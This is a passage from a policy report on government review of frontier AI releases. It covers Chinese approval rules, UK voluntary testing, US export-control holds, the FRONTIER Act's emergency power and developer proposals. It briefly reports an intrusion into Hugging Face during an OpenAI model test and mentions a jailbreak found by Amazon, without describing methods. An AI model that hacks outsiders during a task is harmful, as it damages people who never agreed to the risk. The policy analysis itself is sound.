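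A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks the company must test for, including content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of privacy. The company must test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of forbidden ones, but no more than 5% of those on a list of harmless ones. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

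These tests mainly cover what a model writes, so a model could pass them and still be very good at finding software flaws. The Chinese procedure is strong evidence that a government can require approval before a model is offered to the public, but weaker evidence that such approval would catch dangerous capabilities.

The rules set no deadline for the security review. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect, but later applicants have often needed several months. Separate rules on algorithm filing give officials 30 working days once the documents are complete. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had passed, 238 of them that year, and the total exceeded 600 by November 2025. A company that only connects its app to an approved model can use a simpler local registration. The approval process has not prevented a large market from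 developing, but the figures do not show how many companies gave up or weakened their products to pass.

After approval, officials can warn a company, order corrections or suspend the service if it breaks the rules. They can also have foreign services blocked.

The Chinese measures do not clearly cover downloadable weights. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to that public. A company may therefore not need approval to publish weights on an international website, as Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have done with many models. It does need approval to run a public chatbot in China on the same model, as does any other company that adapts the weights for its own chatbot. China therefore controls chatbots more tightly than weights, even though published weights, unlike a chatbot, cannot be switched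 off later.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not add a general approval requirement for model weights, so the 2023 generative AI measures still determine which services may launch.

### The United Kingdom's tests by consent

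The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute, part of the technology ministry, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, including hacking and help with chemical or biological weapons, and studies how well their safeguards work. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release, but the agreement was voluntary.

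The institute has nevertheless had access to important models. It tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart in late 2024, and it was among the outside testers of Fable 5. Developers have practical reasons to take part, because the institute has skilled staff and the government knows more than they do about some threats. But each developer decides which version the institute sees, for how long and under what conditions. The testers can warn the company and ministers if they find a serious danger, but the institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

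Other British authorities have powers over particular harms. The communications regulator Ofcom, for example, can ask a court to restrict access to an online service that breaks its duties under the Online Safety Act 2023. Those duties concern illegal content and the protection of children, so Ofcom could not use this power to hold back a model because it is unusually good at hacking.

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence. Ministers later postponed the bill. In March 2025 Lord Holmes, a Conservative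 peer, introduced his own bill to create an AI authority, but it did not become law. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Parliament had given any authority a general power to stop a frontier model's release.

Supporters of a bill argue that a developer could stop cooperating just when the institute's findings matter most. Opponents fear that Britain would lose investment, or that American companies would delay releasing their models there. Legal duties could also make developers share less than they now do voluntarily. Kyle's proposal would have addressed only part of the supporters' concern, because requiring companies to submit to tests does not in itself create a power to act on a bad result.

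### The three systems compared

A company in China must satisfy officials that a new chatbot is acceptable before it can lawfully open it to the public. In the EU and the UK, a new model can go on sale without any action by officials, and in the EU the Commission must justify an order to withdraw it.

| | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The Commission's own inquiry, an alert from the scientific panel or a downstream provider's complaint | A company's plan to open a generative AI service to the public | An agreement between the developer and the institute |
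| **Standard of proof** | Withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate"; an urgent interim ban needs an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage | The company must meet the content and security requirements | None, because the institute cannot issue an order |
| **Deadline** | None for the Commission to act; developers have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine | None for the security review, which often takes months; 30 working days for algorithm filing | Set by agreement |
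| **Publicity** | The Commission announced the first requests but did not publish the recipients' names | Officials publish lists of approved services, but not of refusals | The institute publishes some of its findings |
| **Appeal** | EU courts can review the Commission's decisions | General administrative review and court action, with no special procedure in the 2023 measures | No order to appeal against |

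## What official involvement gains and costs

Companies know their models better than any government does, but they also profit from releasing them. Officials can improve a release decision if they weigh harms that the company overlooks or know something it doesn't. They can also make the decision worse by acting too late, on weak evidence or for political reasons. Most of what is known about official involvement comes from a few American disputes in a single year, which is more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how common they are.

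### Harm to outsiders

A developer is likely to take too much risk with a model because it earns the revenue, while much of the possible damage falls on people who never bought the model. Hugging Face, for example, was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the July intrusion. American law may not make the developer pay for such damage. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* points out that an employer is liable when its staff cause harm in pursuit of its business, but not when an AI agent does the same.

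Congress could change liability law and leave release decisions alone. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents. Liability would suit a case like Hugging Face, where the victim and culprit are known and the loss is limited. It would work less well for an attack that kills hundreds of people, because money cannot undo the harm and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

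Concern for outsiders is also a reason to oversee what developers do before release, since the Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test.

### Classified knowledge

Intelligence agencies have information about foreign hackers that a company cannot get on its own. Officials suspected that one Mythos Preview partner had ties to China. The suspicion is disputed, but if it was right, Anthropic might never have discovered those ties alone.

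This is a good reason to let officials comment on a list of partners, but a weaker reason to let them decide on a whole release. That decision also depends on the model's abilities and safeguards, which the developer's staff usually understand better.

Secrecy also makes official mistakes harder to correct, because a company cannot rebut evidence it has not seen. The Atlantic Council accepts that some details of the government's tests may have to stay classified, but wants the criteria for restricting a model to be public. These criteria would state which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to justify a restriction, how much notice the developer gets and how it can appeal.

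### Democratic authority

The public cannot vote out the managers of an AI company. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledges that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules on frontier risks. He wants democratically accountable standards to replace this "private governance".

American voters seem to care about AI. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the poll combined the two subjects, and the more than 40 ballot measures that voters passed the same day restricted data centres. The poll is therefore little evidence of who voters think should control AI releases.

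Democratic authority also supports legislation better than it supports orders by individual officials. Congress never voted to apply export controls to a chatbot. The Cato Institute fears that executive officials with wide discretion will use it against companies they dislike or models whose answers they dislike. Winning an election does not remove that danger, and a president may have political reasons to single out a company.

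### Technical capacity

CAISI is small, and the Atlantic Council notes that it lacks a confirmed director. Private evaluators are not ready to make up for this. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's proposals, finds that most of what the proposals need has yet to be built, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

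Congress could pay for more experts, and a small agency can still check a developer's evidence without repeating every test. But having too few experts matters more as the agency's measures become harsher. A developer may lose a few days investigating a mistaken warning about a flaw, whereas a mistaken shutdown order deprives customers of the product.

An agency also needs information it cannot easily produce itself. The Atlantic Council recommends that the thresholds for a review not depend on information companies volunteer, so that companies don't hide bad results.

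### Delay

Trump dropped the planned 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American development relative to China, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The newsletter writer thezvi, who favours formal review of the largest models, replies in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that CAISI's tests have not appreciably slowed releases. This is only weak evidence about compulsory review because, as he also notes, the tests had carried no consequences, so a developer could release a model whatever the testers thought of it.

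The two interventions of June 2026 delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days and kept Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks, but neither ended a product. The effects on users could be more serious, because some of the people who lost access to Fable 5 were using it to repair software.

### Favouritism

The R Street Institute objects that the government restricted a company it was already fighting in court, but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could perform the same hacking tasks. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, but did not order it to. Officials cited Fable 5's greater abilities, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether that was the real reason.

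Neil Chilson, a critic of pre-release licensing whom thezvi discusses, argues that informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with good connections. thezvi agrees and adds that informal decisions make planning impossible and invite corruption. These objections support clear rules more than they support keeping the government out. Anthropic proposes that an agency hold all equally capable models to the same standards and that developers be able to challenge its measures quickly in court.

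### Companies that know the rules

The large companies that have seen the unpublished review framework can prepare for it, while smaller rivals have to guess what it requires. Publishing it would remove this advantage, but a start-up would still find it harder than a company with thousands of employees to pay for the auditors and lawyers needed to comply.

Some proposals exempt smaller companies from most duties. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would need continuous outside assessment. But the bill's emergency powers would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26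 operations, which makes sense because a small company's model can be dangerous too.

Large companies may also help write the rules. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic's draft sets a high bar for blocking a model and would apply to Anthropic itself. This does not make the draft wrong, but lawmakers should also ask smaller developers and people likely to be harmed by AI where they would set the bar.

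### Customers abroad and foreign models

The R Street Institute argues that the June order gave other countries a reason to build their own AI or find other suppliers. In the spring, according to thezvi, the European Union had wanted Anthropic to give important European companies access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was willing, but the White House refused. That refusal might also reasonably make a European bank hesitate to depend on a product that the US government can withhold.

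The loss of customers is so far mostly a prediction, and R Street gives no figures for it. Official tests could also make a model more attractive abroad. Lehane argues that technical leadership is worth little if people and governments do not trust the technology enough to use it. Foreign buyers may therefore welcome a predictable review but still resent a sudden cut-off.

An American order against an American company also leaves foreign models available, such as Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. If attackers can switch models, a hold mainly hurts the restricted company's customers. But if the American model is well ahead, a hold can give defenders time to repair their systems before others catch up. Lehane credits his colleague Greg Brockman with the term "defenders window" for this period.

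### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether alternatives exist. Suppose officials want to hold back a model for *d* days, at a cost of *C* a day to the company and its users. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *q* the share of the harm that the hold would prevent, and *L* the loss if nobody acts. The hold is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *d* × *C*

The figures below are invented, except for the 18 days that the controls on Fable 5 lasted. The cost is $50 million a day and the possible loss is $10 billion.

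| Length of hold | Cost of hold | Share of harm prevented (*q*) | Chance of danger (*p*) must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | $900 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 18 days | $900 million | 0.05 | 1.8, which is impossible |
| 2 days | $100 million | 0.3 | about 0.03 |
| 45 days | $2.25 billion | 0.3 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the hold would prevent $3 billion of harm if the danger were real, so officials need to be more than 30% sure of the danger to justify it. They could be wrong in well over half of such cases and still do more good than harm on average. In the second row, the hold prevents only 5% of the harm because other models already offer the same capability. That benefit is worth at most $500 million, which is less than the hold costs, so the hold is a mistake even if the danger is certain.

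The two-day hold needs much less evidence, but it would probably prevent less harm than a longer one unless the developer could fix the problem in that time. If it prevented only 5% of the harm, *p* would have to exceed 0.2. A brief pause to check an alarming report can therefore be reasonable even when the same evidence wouldn't justify an 18-day shutdown.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It uses a single figure for the loss, although a small chance of an enormous disaster may matter more than a likely loss of $10 billion. It adds together costs to the company and harm to strangers, regardless of who bears them. It also assumes that somebody can estimate *p* honestly, but the developer has a reason to underestimate it, and officials who have already acted have a reason to overestimate it.

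A hold can also cause harm by taking a useful tool away from defenders. If that harm exceeds what the hold prevents, *q* is negative. But testers may learn something during the hold that makes later releases safer, and officials could reduce the harm from a hold by restricting only one function or group of users. For downloadable weights, timing matters most. A hold before publication might prevent nearly all the harm, while a hold a week later might prevent almost none.

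Finally, the calculation treats each hold as a separate event. If one badly justified order leads other companies to hide their test results or foreign customers to leave, the harm continues after the model is available again.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The Act defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does. The power also covers development and internal use, so it could apply to a dangerous test.

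An order would go through these steps:

- The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
- The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
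- The provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
- The final order expires after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it on the basis of a new finding.

This procedure is much clearer than the one Anthropic had in June. Every order must include the conditions that would end it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met. Four congressional committees receive a copy within three days. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

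But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary appoints, would judge the Secretary's own order. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on certain constitutional claims. A dispute as short as the one over Fable 5 could therefore easily end before a judge considered the evidence.

It is also doubtful whether Amazon's jailbreak would have met the bill's definition of danger. Anthropic would have argued that other models could do the same things. That argument might have failed, because the bill exempts publicly accessible information only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model".

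Section 8 would prevent officials from using other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This could stop them from using export controls as they did in June, but they might avoid the limit by citing a different reason, such as the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the model.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a legal power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments that goes beyond current law and the bills then before Congress. The framework published with it in June includes several versions of this power for lawmakers to consider. In one, the agency could act only if a developer had failed to complete the required reports, used an unsuitable evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The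 agency could not act on its own assessment of the danger.

This would limit political interference but make the evaluator crucial. An agency with credible intelligence about a danger might have to wait for an evaluator to confirm it. Anthropic warns that companies may choose the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

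The draft bill that Anthropic pitched in October is narrower and leaves any suspension to a federal judge. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

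The Cato Institute also wants a judge to decide before any shutdown, with the burden of proof on the government and faster procedures for emergencies. That would protect developers better than the House bill, but a dangerous model could stay on sale while lawyers prepare their arguments. Under a possible compromise in Anthropic's June framework, an agency could act at once in an emergency, but its measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The Atlantic Council would have emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. But it would require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which could come too late to prevent an attack.

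### Tests, evaluators and industry rules

OpenAI's September proposal calls for compulsory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* also lists evaluation gates before deployment, but the only one Lehane describes is a gate OpenAI introduced for its own internal use of Astra. He does want governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that under OpenAI's earlier blueprint, the evaluator could not block a release.

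Some lawmakers would require more before a release. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable NIST standards and independent audits before release, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go even further than Hawley and Blumenthal's compulsory testing programme, prohibiting the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

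A law that requires an audit must also set out the consequences of a bad result, or the developer may still be free to release the model. If the law bars release until the model passes, it also needs a deadline for the testers and the safeguards that courts expect of licensing schemes.

An industry body could act without waiting for Congress. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have one, FINRA, which can fine or expel its members under government supervision. An AI version could draw on the companies' own experts and update its tests quickly. But its members would be judging their competitors, and they might delay a rival's model for commercial reasons or be lenient with each other to keep standards low.

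Evaluators embedded in a company could spot problems during training, long before an outside auditor receives a finished model. They would be most useful if they could speak publicly and the company could not dismiss them for it. Even with that protection, they could warn others but not block a release unless a law or contract gave them a veto.

Congress could also choose not to create any new power. Developers would then keep the formal right to decide on releases, but officials could still make requests and rely on older laws, as they did in June. A company might therefore face less official interference under a narrow statute than it would without a new law.

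| Proposal | Who decides on a halt | Standard | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | At once in an emergency | Hearing within 30 days of a request; normally no court until a final order |
| **Anthropic's October draft** | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent danger above a fixed threshold | Depends on the court | A judge decides before the halt |
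| **OpenAI's national rules** | Developer; its proposed evaluator has no veto | Common tests and safety standards | Not specified | Not specified |
| **Cantwell's pre-release audits** | Not specified | NIST standards | Before release | Not specified |
| **Industry body** | Depends on its charter | Standards the industry sets | Potentially fast | Depends on its charter |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Developer | Developer's own framework | Can warn during training | None needed, since they cannot order a halt |
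| **No new power** | Developer, unless officials use an older law | Depends on that law | Hours in the Fable 5 case | Very limited under export law |

### The bills after the elections

Congress did not act before the November elections. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers were far from consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that a few senators were still trying to act. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International.

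The FRONTIER Act has Republican and Democratic sponsors, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it must start again in the next one. Trahan's revised version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, according to Lau and colleagues. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

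Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that usually end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill through unlimited debate. To override a presidential veto, they will need 67 votes in the Senate and, if every member votes, 290 in the House. They also disagree among themselves. National Law Review reports that their ideas range from NIST standards to federal charters for AI companies, similar to the charters banks hold. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority.

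A narrow bill with Republican support has a better chance of becoming law than a broad licensing system, and supporters could attach it to a defence or spending bill that Trump would find hard to reject. The Cato Institute welcomes this because it expects the threat of a veto to limit regulation. But Trump might veto even a narrow bill if it restricted his power to act against AI companies.

The new majorities in Congress can investigate the existing system without the president's signature. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) identifies the voluntary pre-release reviews as a likely subject, and committees will be able to subpoena documents. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. In November, members of both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans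 to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.
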